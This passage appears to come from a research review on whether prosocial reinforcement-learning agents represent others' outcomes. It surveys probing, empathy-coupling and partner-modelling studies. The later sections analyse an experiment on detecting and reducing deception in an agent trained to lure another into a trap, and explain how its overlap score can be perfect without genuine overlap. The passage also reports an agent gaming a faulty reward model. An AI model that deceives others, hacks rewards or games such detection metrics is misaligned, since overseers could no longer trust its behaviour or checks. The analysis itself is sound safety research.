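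The policy needs less information than the critic because it only has to pick an action. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the smallest summary of the world that still allows the best possible behaviour, which groups together all situations with the same best action. The best action can stay the same while its value changes a great deal.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent earns reward for each correct decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. Its policy needs two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". Its critic needs to represent how many parts remain, since that determines how much reward is left to earn, but not whether the current part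 is sound. An agent with only the critic's ideal representation would do best to reject everything.

In Cleanup, too, "clean when the river is dirty" can be an excellent policy for an altruist, and it requires no information about anyone's welfare. McKee and colleagues found that agents with higher angles left for the river while more apples were still in view, but a different threshold for the number of visible apples could produce that difference. In HarvestPatch, "leave the last apple in a patch" requires only counting. Concern for others shaped these rules during training, but the finished network doesn't have to contain any trace of that concern.

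Real networks don't shrink to the minimum, however. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, and compared a shared network with separate ones for the policy and the critic. With PPO, a common training algorithm, they measured these changes when they separated the two:

| Information in the network about | Policy's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
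| The value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two situations follow one another | −96% | +324% |

Most of this matches the theory, but the policy's network gained information about value, which it shouldn't need. Garcin and colleagues traced the gain to the agent's experience. The critic influences which actions training reinforces, and the agents with separate networks ended up in situations where value was easier to infer. The policy's network extracted about the same fraction of the available information as before.

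These are single-player games, but the effect matters when comparing orientations. An agent that spends more time near others has more information about them in its observations, and so probably in its hidden state, whatever its orientation. In HarvestPatch, this would leave the prosocial agents with less information about others, since agents with higher angles kept slightly further away from them.

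In McKee and colleagues' agents, the policy and critic share a network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general treatment of the field, notes that the two may work best with different features, and that whichever has the stronger training signal can shape the network in ways that make the other perform worse. If a probe finds the co-players' expected reward in a shared hidden state, the critic may be the only part that uses it.

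### Why a selfish agent may need to know

A competitive agent has to represent at least as much about its co-players as a cooperative one does. At −45°, the critic's target is proportional to the agent's own expected reward minus the others', so the others' reward has the same weight as at 45° but the opposite sign. At −90°, which Peng and colleagues call sadistic, the target depends only on the others' expected reward.

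A purely selfish agent has no such term in its target, but its own reward may depend on what the others do next. If co-players go where they expect the most apples, an agent that can predict where they will go can get there first or avoid the crowd. An agent that extorts or steals needs to know who has something worth taking. In Madhushani and colleagues' Stag Hunt and Chicken, it was a selfish agent that learned to respond to its partners. A selfish agent might well therefore contain more information about its partner than an SVO agent that treats everyone alike.

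### Four hypotheses

Suppose an experimenter can read and alter the hidden states of two agents trained in the same game, one prosocial and one selfish. The agents could differ internally in at least four ways, which would lead to different experimental results.

| Hypothesis | Reading the hidden state | Altering it | Changing the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only prosocial agents represent others' outcomes | A probe for co-players' expected reward works on the prosocial agent and fails on the selfish one | Raising or lowering the represented outcome changes what the prosocial agent does | The prosocial agent helps in new ways if it can tell that they benefit others |
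| All agents represent others' outcomes but weigh them differently | The probe works about equally well on both | The same alteration affects the two agents' choices differently, and affects a competitor's in the opposite direction to a cooperator's | The selfish agent uses what it knows about others to get more for itself |
| Prosocial agents represent self and other alike | A probe fitted to the agent's own outcomes also works for co-players' outcomes, and does so better in the prosocial agent | An alteration that makes the agent seek reward for itself also makes it seek reward for others | The prosocial agent may confuse its own situation with a co-player's |
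| There are only local habits | The probe does no better on the prosocial agent once the experimenter allows for what each agent can see | Altering the represented outcome, if there is one, changes little | The agent goes on cleaning a dirty river when nobody gains from it |

Each hypothesis can be true of a different part of the same agent. For example, the critic's value estimates might depend on everyone's outcomes while the policy produces habitual responses.

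In the projection form, the information a critic needs about others' outcomes depends on the size of $\sin\theta$ and not on its sign, so competitive agents need it just as altruistic ones do. This counts against a simple version of the idea that only prosocial agents represent others' outcomes. Testing this would require agents at negative angles, which McKee and colleagues left out of their experiments.

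The formula also allows a more specific prediction from the idea that prosocial agents represent self and other alike. If the likeness comes from how the critic values rewards, it should be greatest where a unit of reward for the agent counts the same as a unit for a co-player. This happens at 45° with one co-player and at about 76° with four, because the formula averages over co-players. Beyond that angle, measures of self-other overlap should decline, because the most altruistic agents, at 90°, value only their co-players' reward.

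### Seeing a partner's need and sharing it

Mohamed and colleagues take a distinction from psychology between cognitive empathy, which is working out how someone else is doing, and motivational empathy, which is wanting them to do well. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) separated the two experimentally. Their agents are homeostats, rewarded for keeping an internal energy level near a set point. The distance from the set point is the agent's drive, and the reward at each step is proportional to how much the drive has fallen.

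The simplest of their three environments is modelled on experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent (the Possessor) has food, and the other (the Partner) can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with probability 0.1 at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. At every step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, and otherwise after 2,000 steps.

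Yoshida and Man varied two things independently: whether the Possessor could see the Partner's energy, and whether the Partner's drive counted towards its own, with a weight of 0.5. They trained 20 agents in each condition.

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Shares the Partner's drive | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food, and episodes stay short |
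| Cognitive | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the Partner needs it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food more often when the Partner is low |

So seeing the Partner's need didn't produce helping, and sharing it did, even in agents that couldn't see it.

This follows from the reward, in which low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. A Possessor that eats has no risk of going low on that step, while one with high energy that passes the food has a 10% risk, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Passing benefits the Possessor only with coupling, when feeding a low Partner lowers the Possessor's own drive by $0.5 \times 2.94 = 1.47$, much more than the 0.29 it risks. An agent that can't see the Partner can still do well by passing food at regular intervals, because the longer the Partner goes unfed, the more likely it is to be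 low. That would be a local habit as defined in the table of hypotheses, even though the agent's reward includes its partner's state.

The Possessor also loses little when the Partner starves. Its reward at each step is the reduction in its drive, so its rewards over an episode, before discounting, add up to its starting drive minus its final drive. Living longer earns no extra reward. If Yoshida and Man had rewarded the Possessor for each step the episode lasted, a selfish Possessor that could see the Partner's energy would have had good reason to feed it. They found that knowing about a need doesn't lead an agent to help when helping doesn't increase its own reward, which doesn't rule out the strategic cooperator.

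Their third environment comes closer to testing that. Both agents move around a field and can feed each other, and an accident occasionally leaves one of them unable to move until its partner brings food. An agent that rescues its partner might later need rescuing itself, but agents without coupling didn't learn to help here either. The incentive was weak, though. Each agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one.

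Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, then removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. A fixed random network, the same for every agent, converts each agent's energy into an outward "expression" of five numbers. The Possessor knows its own energy and sees its own expression, so it can train a decoder to infer energy from expression and then apply that decoder to the Partner. This resembles Mohamed and colleagues' use of an agent's own reward model to judge others.

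The test of the decoder used a grid with food at one end and the Partner at the other, where the Possessor has to carry food across. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived after training, with 95% confidence intervals. In the first and last columns, the Possessor receives the decoder's estimate of the Partner's energy.

| Decoder | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
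| Trained | 342 ± 36 | 2147 ± 558 | 2812 ± 368 |
| Untrained | 295 ± 26 | 1628 ± 795 | 1182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the agents in the cognitive condition were apparently not feeding theirs. Giving the Possessor the raw expression instead of the decoded energy made no significant difference in the full condition (2625 ± 499). More surprisingly, coupling to the output of an untrained decoder still kept the Partner alive longer. Yoshida and Man don't explain this, but suggest it is related to energy being continuous in the grid, since they didn't see it in the simpler environment. Perhaps an untrained decoder's output still changes when the Partner eats, sometimes in a direction that rewards feeding it.

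In the grid, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, so the same food reduces it more when the Partner is hungrier. A portion adds 0.1 to the Partner's energy, which lowers its drive by 0.09 if its energy is at −0.5 but by only 0.01 if it is at −0.1. An agent that shares this drive should benefit from representing how hungry its partner is, whereas a projection-form agent values every apple equally. For a designer who wants agents to represent others' welfare, changing the shape of the reward would probably work better than raising the angle.

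These experiments can't show which of the four hypotheses is true of trained agents, because Yoshida and Man built the differences in by choosing which agents received the Partner's energy as an input and which had the Partner's drive in their reward. They measured behaviour but report no readings of the recurrent layer, although it would be easy to probe, with only 16 units in the food-sharing environment and 32 in the grid. The cognitive condition would be especially interesting to probe because those agents receive the Partner's energy at every step but have no use for it. If a probe could still read the Partner's energy from their hidden state, the network would clearly be carrying information about another agent's need without acting on it.

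### When the reward for helping stops

In the SVO agents of the earlier sections, the orientation is part of the training program. If training continues after someone removes the social term, nothing in the network preserves the preference. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, gave an agent a way to preserve it. While a caregiver rewards the agent, the agent trains a second network to predict that reward from the current situation and action. After the caregiver leaves, this internal reward model supplies the reward.

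Their helping task takes place on small grids, where a green agent tries to reach a green square but a boulder blocks its path. Only the learner can pick up and move the boulder. The caregiver rewards the learner when the green agent arrives. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver leaves and training continues. Over ten runs, agents without the internal model soon stopped helping, while those with it kept helping in grids they hadn't seen.

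The internal model has to be accurate. In a simpler task, where the learner itself had to reach the square, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the agent collected more and more internal reward while reaching the square less often. In one example, it had learned to move in loops that the faulty model rewarded.

Here too, the researchers supplied the crucial component, so the experiment shows that an internal stand-in for a social reward can sustain helping, but not that agents develop one unprompted. The stand-in also does not have to represent the other agent's welfare. The caregiver gives the reward when the green agent is on the green square, and a network can predict that reward by recognising the picture. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out a related problem. If the caregiver rewarded the learner for moving the boulder, which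 might be the more natural moment for praise, the learner would come to treat moving boulders as the goal. One could test whether the learner has learned to value the green agent's success or only the sight of it on a green square by giving the green agent a different destination and seeing whether the learner helps it get there or to the green square.

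## Partner information inside networks trained to cooperate

Researchers have repeatedly found information about the partner inside agents trained to cooperate. Most of these agents earn their rewards jointly, though, so even a purely selfish agent would have good reason to track its partner. In the most detailed experiment, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*) trained pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents on closely matched tasks and examined the activity inside both.

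### Two agents that have to arrive together

The artificial agents move around an 8 × 8 grid. A barrier divides it into one strip for each agent. Each strip has a "nose poke" tile towards one end and a "water" tile towards the other, named after the ports in the mice's chamber. An agent pokes or drinks by stepping onto the matching tile. The tiles move after every success, so a memorised route doesn't work.

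Training had two phases of 16 million steps each. In the noncooperative phase, an agent earned 4 points for every poke followed by a drink, whatever the other agent did. In the cooperative phase, a poke counted only if the partner also poked within two steps. An agent's reward for an episode was then

$$4N_{\text{correct}} - 0.5N_{\text{miss}} - 0.1N_{\text{steps}}$$

where $N_{\text{correct}}$ counts the matched pokes followed by a drink, $N_{\text{miss}}$ the unmatched pokes, and $N_{\text{steps}}$ the steps spent on anything other than poking and drinking. Of the 4 points, 2 came with the poke and 2 with the drink.

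Each agent had its own network, in which a recurrent layer of 256 units fed two output layers, one for the policy and one for the critic. At every step, the network received the positions of both agents, both poke tiles and the agent's own water tile. After the cooperative phase, the researchers mixed the ten pairs so that each agent met many partners.

The agents learned to wait for a partner that was still far from its tile, standing still or stepping back until the two were about equally close. Agents that waited more also earned more with partners from other pairs, though the relationship was modest ($R^2 = 0.25$). Deleting the partner's position from the input sharply reduced the number of successful pokes in the cooperative phase but made no difference in the noncooperative phase. Agents trained without this input from the start learned to poke and drink alone but never to cooperate.

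### How much of the hidden state follows the partner

When two agents approach their tiles together, their positions are correlated, so a unit that tracks the agent's own position will also seem to track the partner's. To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the hidden state both positions explained together, then shuffled the partner's positions in time, so they no longer matched events, and measured again. The drop is the variance that only the partner's position explains. If the explained variance fell from 50% to 42%, for example, the partner's unique share would be 8%.

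The share of variance explained only by the partner's position was higher after the cooperative phase than after the noncooperative one, and the share explained only by the agent's own position was lower. The partner's share was still small, at most about 15% in the paper's plot. After cooperative training, more single units tracked the partner's distance from its poke tile, but more also tracked the agent's own distance, even though the agent's unique share had fallen. These results can both be true if many units came to respond to both distances, because the unique shares leave out whatever the two positions explain jointly.

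Jiang and colleagues measured the same 20 agents at two stages, so the cooperative networks had also trained for longer. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the change, since a noncooperative agent has no use for its partner's position. However, they report no comparison group that continued noncooperative training.

The mice showed a similar pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in social decisions. Mice with more neurons that tracked the partner's position cooperated better, but the number that tracked their own position made no difference. An opaque divider between the mice reduced the share of partner-position neurons by 76% and the share of own-position neurons by 23%.

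### Removing the "hold" and "proceed" units

To test whether the agents used this information, Jiang and colleagues picked out two kinds of unit. Hold units are most active when the agent is close to its own poke tile and the partner is still far from the other tile. Proceed units are most active when both agents are close. They ranked the units by how well they fitted each description, then let the agents play with up to 40 of the 256 units set to zero.

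| Units set to zero | Total pokes | Successful pokes | Missed pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Little change | Fewer | More |
| Proceed | Down 73% | Fewer | No increase |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Without its hold units, an agent kept poking but no longer waited for its partner. This is good evidence that the network's encoding of the partner's position restrains the agent's own action.

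The result for the proceed units is harder to interpret. These units are active when the agent is near its own tile, and a poke consists of stepping onto that tile, so removing them may simply have stopped agents from completing an approach. The random units are a weak control for this because they had no significant correlation with the positions. Removing units that follow only the agent's own distance to its tile would be more informative. If the number of pokes then fell just as far, the drop would have little to do with information about the partner.

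*Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation that uses the same poking task, also describes agents with two attention heads, which determine how much weight a network gives each input. One head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings, without being assigned these roles. These agents handled new social situations better than agents with a single head. So training can separate information about the partner from other information, and an agent can benefit from this separation without any change in its social value orientation.

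### Activity that two networks share

Jiang and colleagues' laboratory had previously studied how much activity two interacting individuals share. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* describes this work, which Xingjian Zhang, Nguyen Phi and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They divided each individual's neural activity into a shared part, containing patterns synchronised with the other individual's, and a unique part. For instance, if a weighted sum of one agent's units rises and falls together with a weighted sum of the other's, that pattern belongs to the shared part.

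Researchers found shared activity in the prefrontal cortex of interacting mice, and the shared part was larger in inhibitory neurons than in excitatory ones. They then applied the same analysis to artificial agents in social and non-social tasks. Shared activity emerged as the agents learned to interact, and disrupting it substantially reduced their social behaviour, though UCLA Health gives no figure for the reduction.

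Moving in step doesn't fully account for the shared activity, which UCLA Health says arises because each individual represents what the other is doing. But an agent can follow another's actions closely without wishing it well. A pursuer and its target would probably share much activity too, since each has to respond to the other's moves. The measure also compares two networks at the same moment, so it can't show whether one network treats its own situation and its partner's alike.

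### What joint rewards conceal

In Jiang and colleagues' task, a successful poke pays both agents the same. Apart from small differences in when each agent drinks, $\bar r = r$, and the projection form becomes

$$U = r\cos\theta + r\sin\theta = (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)\,r$$

The factor in brackets is 1 at 0°, 1.41 at 45° and 1 at 90°. It changes the size of the reward without changing which outcomes are better, so selfish, prosocial and altruistic agents should all learn the same behaviour. The reward vanishes only at −45°, and below that an agent should try to make both agents fail. The penalty form can't distinguish the orientations either. If both agents always earn the same, the reward angle is always 45°, and the penalty is the same whatever the agent does.

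Jiang and colleagues trained each agent only on its own reward, which is equivalent to an assigned orientation of 0°. All the partner information they found was therefore in selfish agents, so partner information in general can't be treated as a sign of concern for others.

A selfish critic and an altruistic one should both produce the pattern seen in the critic's output. In the cooperative phase, the critic's prediction rose when the partner poked, but only if the agent was one or two steps from its own tile. If the agent is further away, it can't match the poke in time and neither of them gets anything. In the noncooperative phase, the prediction stayed flat when the partner poked.

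Researchers have so far found only the partner's location encoded in these networks. The agents lack some of the information they would need to track how well the partner is doing, because they never observe the partner's water tile, where the partner collects half its points. An agent might infer from its partner's movements that the partner has drunk, but Jiang and colleagues don't test for this.

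The mice represented their partner's position more strongly just before a successful poke than while they were drinking, as we would expect if they use the information to time their pokes. This doesn't show that they ignored each other's rewards, since a drinking mouse's position is a poor indication of how much it is getting.

### Equal stakes, different control

If agents track their partners because it is useful, then how closely they do so should depend on what they can do with the information, even among agents with the same interest in a partner's success. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports a relevant experiment with agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup for a joint reward. The partner's speed at each of the two jobs varies between episodes, and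 the agent has to work it out by watching.

In the main condition, the agent could decide at every step which job its partner did. In the second, it met the same range of partners but had no control over them. In the third, it could assign jobs but trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues then paired agents from all three conditions with 46 partners in five kitchens and trained linear probes to read the partner's two speeds from each agent's hidden state.

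At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data. They improved in all three conditions as the agents gained experience with their partners. Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and could direct them, and significantly lower for agents that could not direct their partners. Agents in both groups received the same reward as their partners, so a difference in concern for their partners can't explain the gap.

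The probes may partly be detecting the agent's own choices or the progress of the cooking, rather than a model of the partner. An agent that gives a partner the job that partner does faster will have traces of that decision in its hidden state, and the decision is correlated with the partner's speeds. The results for single-partner agents add to this suspicion. These agents had no reason during training to distinguish fast partners from slow ones, yet a two-dimensional map of their hidden states was more clearly organised by partner speed than the map for agents that had encountered every kind of partner but could not direct them.

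### Reading a co-player when interests conflict

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have decoded co-players' rewards or returns from the hidden state of a trained reinforcement-learning agent in a mixed-motive game. Such work is rare in general. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in their field and suggest probing every agent throughout training. Mohamed and colleagues' agents contain an estimate of their co-players' rewards, but only because the designers trained a separate model to produce it.

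In the closest work, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), researchers at Columbia University and MQube Cognition had a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 250 30-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against five kinds of fixed opponent. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut this text off after each sentence, added a multiple-choice question about what kind of opponent the model faced or what it would do, and recorded the probability of each answer at the network's final layer.

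The model's estimate of its opponent tended to settle before its choice of action. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the estimate typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning and the choice at 98%. After recognising such an opponent, the model usually defected. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Against tit-for-tat, where lasting cooperation gives the highest payoff, a correct estimate made cooperation more likely. Whether the model exploited an opponent it had recognised or cooperated with it depended on which gave the model the higher payoff.

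The researchers also translated activity in earlier layers into the words the model was close to producing, and found concepts such as exploitation and punishment even when they were absent from the written reasoning. These concepts are about what the opponent might do to the model. A probe for concern for the opponent would naturally target the opponent's score, which the researchers plot for a sample game. But the prompt contains the payoff table and the last ten rounds, so the network could compute most of that score whether or not it used it.

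Other researchers have looked for generosity in language models rather than knowledge of a co-player. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that adding an "altruism" direction to a model's activations raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55 in the Dictator Game, where one player divides money and the other has no say. Subtracting the direction was less effective, and subtracting a lot of it made the model more generous again. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a direction found in the Dictator Game also raised contributions and investments in other economic games.

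That paper includes versions of the Dictator Game in which the recipient gets either 25 cents or four dollars for each dollar given. This separates what the model gives from what the other player receives. Adding the direction increased giving here too, but a direction that only increased the size of gifts would do the same. If the direction encoded concern for the recipient, it would probably have more effect when the recipient gets four dollars for each dollar given than when they get 25 cents.

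*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcome by building agents that do neither, agents that only predict, and agents that do both. In its game, agents that put a negative weight on their partner's welfare behaved almost exactly like agents that put no weight on it, so an observer of that game would find it very hard to distinguish spite from indifference. The designers set these weights by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained network would contain anything similar.

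### Giving the two agents separate rewards

Jiang and colleagues' task would need only small changes to test for social value orientation, and one of their controls already makes some of them. They gave one agent random rewards unrelated to poking or drinking and left its partner's rewards unchanged. The partner learned to poke on its own, but the pair never learned to coordinate. Jiang and colleagues report only behaviour for this control.

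The agent with random rewards had an orientation of 0° and no reason to wait for its partner. If a designer added the partner's reward in the projection form, any positive angle up to 90° would give it a reason. Waiting at the tile would gain it nothing for itself, so reliable waiting would be much better evidence of a working orientation than anything in the original task. An agent at −45° would also have to follow its partner closely, because it would benefit from making the partner miss. The partner's position should therefore be easy to find in both agents' networks, but finding it wouldn't show which agent was prosocial.

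The mouse experiment also had a separate-rewards condition, in which one mouse received water for every poke and its neighbour received water only when the two poked together. The first mouse could have helped by waiting, but the neighbour succeeded no more often than expected by chance. The first mouse may have been indifferent or never learned what its neighbour needed.

To separate the partner's outcome from its position, the experimenter has to vary the outcome while the movements stay the same. Suppose a matched poke always earns the agent 4 points, but earns the partner 4 in some trials and nothing in others, and a signal tells the agent which kind of trial it is in. Under the projection form, a matched poke is then worth:

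| Orientation | Partner earns 4 | Partner earns 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | 0 | 2.83 | −2.83 |
| 0° | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 45° | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 90° | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Jiang and colleagues already record the critic's output when the partner pokes. In this version, that output should rise with the partner's payoff in a prosocial agent, fall in a competitive one and stay level in a selfish one. A probe for the payoff would be less decisive, because every agent receives the payoff signal as input and the probe might detect it in any of them.

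The partner must not see the signal. If it did, it might hurry towards its tile only when a poke produced a reward, and a selfish agent could then benefit from tracking that reward to predict when its partner would arrive.

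## Whether prosocial agents represent self and other more alike

The idea that prosocial agents represent themselves and others similarly comes from studies of human empathy. Researchers call this similarity self-other overlap.

### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

*Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019) compares brain scans of 29 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with those of 28 matched controls. In the first run, each participant watched a stranger wait for and then receive painful pressure on the thumbnail. The second run was the same, except that the researchers first asked the participant to imagine how the stranger was feeling. In the third run, the participant received the pressure. A sound signaled whether each trial would hurt, so the researchers could study the fear before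 the pain separately from the pain.

They then trained a classifier, which works much like a probe, on the participant's brain activity during the third run to tell painful trials from painless ones. They tested it on the runs in which the same person had only watched, then trained on those runs and tested on the third, and averaged the results. If a classifier trained on someone's brain activity during their own pain can also detect when they are watching a stranger in pain, their brain must represent the two in partly the same way.

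The classifier worked in both groups, in regions that included the right anterior insula, which responds to pain and fear, but it worked better in the donors. For fear, the groups differed in the left anterior insula. For pain, they differed in the right anterior insula, part of the cingulate cortex and a motor region. After the request to empathise, the groups no longer differed detectably for pain. They still differed for fear, but in the cingulate and visual cortex. So at least some of the donors' extra overlap seems to reflect what they do spontaneously, rather than an ability other people lack.

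Most of these group differences were significant only in tests confined to small regions, not across the whole brain. The researchers scanned the donors after they had donated, so the study can't show whether the overlap came before the donation. Donors also needed stronger pressure than controls to report the same pain (40 against 26 pounds per square inch), although adjusting for this didn't remove the differences. An earlier paper from the same laboratory also found more overlap in donors, but it analysed the same scans, so it isn't independent evidence.

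Self-other overlap may not cause people to help, either. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria et al., 2023) compared controls with six groups of unusually altruistic people, including heroic rescuers, organ donors and aid workers. Traits and choices that show how highly people value others' outcomes best distinguished the altruists, who also reported less personal distress. *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish et al., 2015) likewise found that people who tend to feel concern for others made more costly sacrifices, while people who tend to become distressed themselves did not.

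Too much overlap might even hinder helping, because it is useful for a helper to know that the pain is someone else's. *The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation* reviews evidence that people who merge themselves with a victim can become absorbed in their own distress and withdraw. Young children who see someone upset often seek comfort for themselves, and those who can recognise themselves in a mirror are more likely to help later.

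### Brain activity and measured SVO

Donating a kidney is extreme behaviour and isn't a measure of SVO. Neuroscientists have also compared people by measured SVO, but they have mostly looked at how strongly the brain responds. *Representation of economic preferences in the structure and function of the amygdala* reports that the volume and activity of the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other quick reactions, were both related to people's willingness to cooperate. In prosocial people only, amygdala activity came before activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex associated with deliberate control. *The influence of social value orientation and group relations* summarises other brain studies as showing that prosocial people have a stronger electrical response to bad outcomes and more activity in regions related to emotion.

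The timing result bears on whether prosocial people help by intuition while selfish people first have to suppress an egoistic impulse, an idea that *Neuronal correlates of social decision making are influenced by social value orientation* (Kuss, Falk and colleagues, 2015) set out to test. If that idea is right, the two groups might represent a stranger's outcome identically and differ only in how they turn that representation into a choice. A stronger response to an unfair division also doesn't show whether someone cares about the person who got less or about the rule of equal shares. None of these findings shows that people with higher SVO angles represent their own and others' outcomes more alike.

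### The Physical Deception experiment

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried the idea on artificial agents. They used a modified version of Physical Deception, a game with two agents and two landmarks. One landmark is the goal, and the other is a fake that traps the red agent if it goes there. Both agents earn reward for approaching the goal, but only the blue agent can tell which landmark it is, so the red agent follows the blue one. The agents see each other only within a certain radius.

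The blue agent's network receives ten numbers. Six give the relative positions of the landmarks, two give the relative position of the red agent, and two indicate whether the red agent has reached the fake landmark. The numbers pass through two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the output is a velocity.

Carauleanu and colleagues trained two versions of the blue agent for 40,000 episodes each:

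- **The deceptive baseline** was also rewarded when the red agent was close to the fake landmark. It learned to head for the fake first, so that the red agent followed it into the trap, and then went to the goal.
- **The honest baseline** was rewarded only for its own closeness to the goal. It went straight there, with the red agent behind it.

To measure overlap, the researchers take a moment when the red agent is out of range, run the blue agent's network and record the activations of both hidden layers. This is the "self" run. They then edit the observation so that the red agent appears to be within range, leave everything else the same, and run the network again. This is the "other" run. The overlap score is the negative mean squared difference between the two sets of activations:

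$$\text{overlap} = -\frac{1}{128}\sum_{k=1}^{128}\left(a_k^{\text{self}} - a_k^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

The highest possible score is 0, which means that the two runs were identical.

The honest baseline had a higher average score than the deceptive agent. Comparing average scores correctly identified the deceptive agent 94% of the time with 100 to 500 episodes per random seed, and every time with 500 or more. The largest test used 1,500 seeds.

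These seeds were almost certainly repeated runs of the same two networks. The paper describes training one baseline of each kind, which took 80 minutes each. Training 1,500 of each would have taken more than five months on the researchers' single machine. The perfect accuracy therefore shows that one honest network reliably scored higher than one deceptive network, but not how often a newly trained honest agent would outscore a newly trained deceptive one, since two training runs with the same reward might also produce different scores.

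### An agent that ignores others gets a perfect score

In terms of SVO, the deceptive baseline is competitive because it gains when the red agent does badly. The honest baseline is at 0° because it earns nothing for leading the red agent to the goal. The experiment thus compares a competitive agent with an indifferent one, and includes no agent that gains from the red agent's success.

An indifferent agent should do well on this score because the score measures how much the network reacts to the two numbers for the red agent's position, which are all that differs between the two runs. Suppose a unit in the first hidden layer has a weight of 0.5 on the red agent's horizontal position, and the edited observation puts the red agent 2 units to the right. The unit's input changes by 1. With a weight of 0.1, it changes by only 0.2, and the squared difference is 25 times smaller (if the unit's input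 is positive in both runs). If every unit has a weight of zero on both numbers, the runs are identical and the agent gets a perfect score, even though it has no representation of the red agent.

The deceptive agent needs the red agent's location to lure it, while the honest agent has little use for this information. That alone could explain the difference in their scores.

"Self" is an odd name for the first run because the program sets the red agent's relative position to (0, 0) when that agent is out of range, and the network would receive the same values if the two agents were in the same place. The blue agent's own position and prospects are the same in both runs. O'Connell and colleagues, by contrast, compared activity during a person's own pain with activity during somebody else's. The equivalent here would be to compare a situation in which the blue agent is about to reach the goal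 with one in which the red agent is.

The two methods also measure similarity differently. A classifier trained on the agent's own outcomes can work on a co-player's even if the overall activity is very different, provided that the network represents the distinction between good and bad outcomes in the same way. For example, a network might have two units whose activations are (1, 0) when things go well for the agent and (−1, 0) when they go badly. When the same things happen to a co-player, the activations are (1, 5) and (−1, 5). The first unit represents whether the outcome is good or bad, and the second represents whom it happens to. The classifier would work perfectly on the co-player's outcomes, but the mean squared difference would be 12.5 because of the second unit. The overlap score therefore penalises the network for distinguishing the agent from the co-player, even though it represents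 good and bad outcomes identically for both.

Two further problems affect any comparison of scores between networks:

- **Scale.** The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and shrink negative ones by a fixed factor. If someone doubled every weight and bias going into the first hidden layer and halved the weights coming out of it, the agent would behave exactly as before, but the first layer's squared differences would be four times as large.
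- **Situations.** The self run needs a moment when the red agent is out of range. The deceptive agent leaves the red agent in the trap and walks away, while the honest agent usually has it close behind. Their average scores therefore probably come from different kinds of moments.

Dividing by activation size would correct for differences in scale, and running both networks on the same stored observations would correct for differences in the situations they encounter. Even with both corrections, an agent that ignores others could still get a perfect score.

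### Training for overlap

Carauleanu and colleagues also used overlap as a training method. They took the deceptive baseline and trained it for another 10,000 episodes. They kept the deceptive reward but added a loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{MSE}(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}}) + \text{MSE}(v_{\text{current}}, v_{\text{baseline}})$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, $A$ is the activations in each run, and $v$ is the agent's velocity. The first term increases overlap. The second keeps the agent's velocity close to what the deceptive baseline would have chosen from the same observation, so the agent doesn't lose its skills.

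To test whether the agent had become less deceptive, the researchers counted suspicious movements. A movement counted if the red agent was in range, the blue agent was moving towards the fake landmark faster than a threshold speed, and the two landmarks lay in sufficiently different directions. They repeated the count for a grid of thresholds, with eight random seeds. For most thresholds, the agents trained for overlap made fewer suspicious movements than the deceptive baseline. They behaved much like the honest baseline, even though training still rewarded them for trapping the red agent.

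The effect is real, but it doesn't require any concern for the red agent. When the red agent is out of range, the deceptive agent has nobody to lure and presumably heads for the goal. The velocity term preserves that behaviour, and the overlap term makes the network respond the same way when the red agent is in range. In a reply to critics, Carauleanu says similarly that the method encourages an agent to act as it would if it observed only itself.

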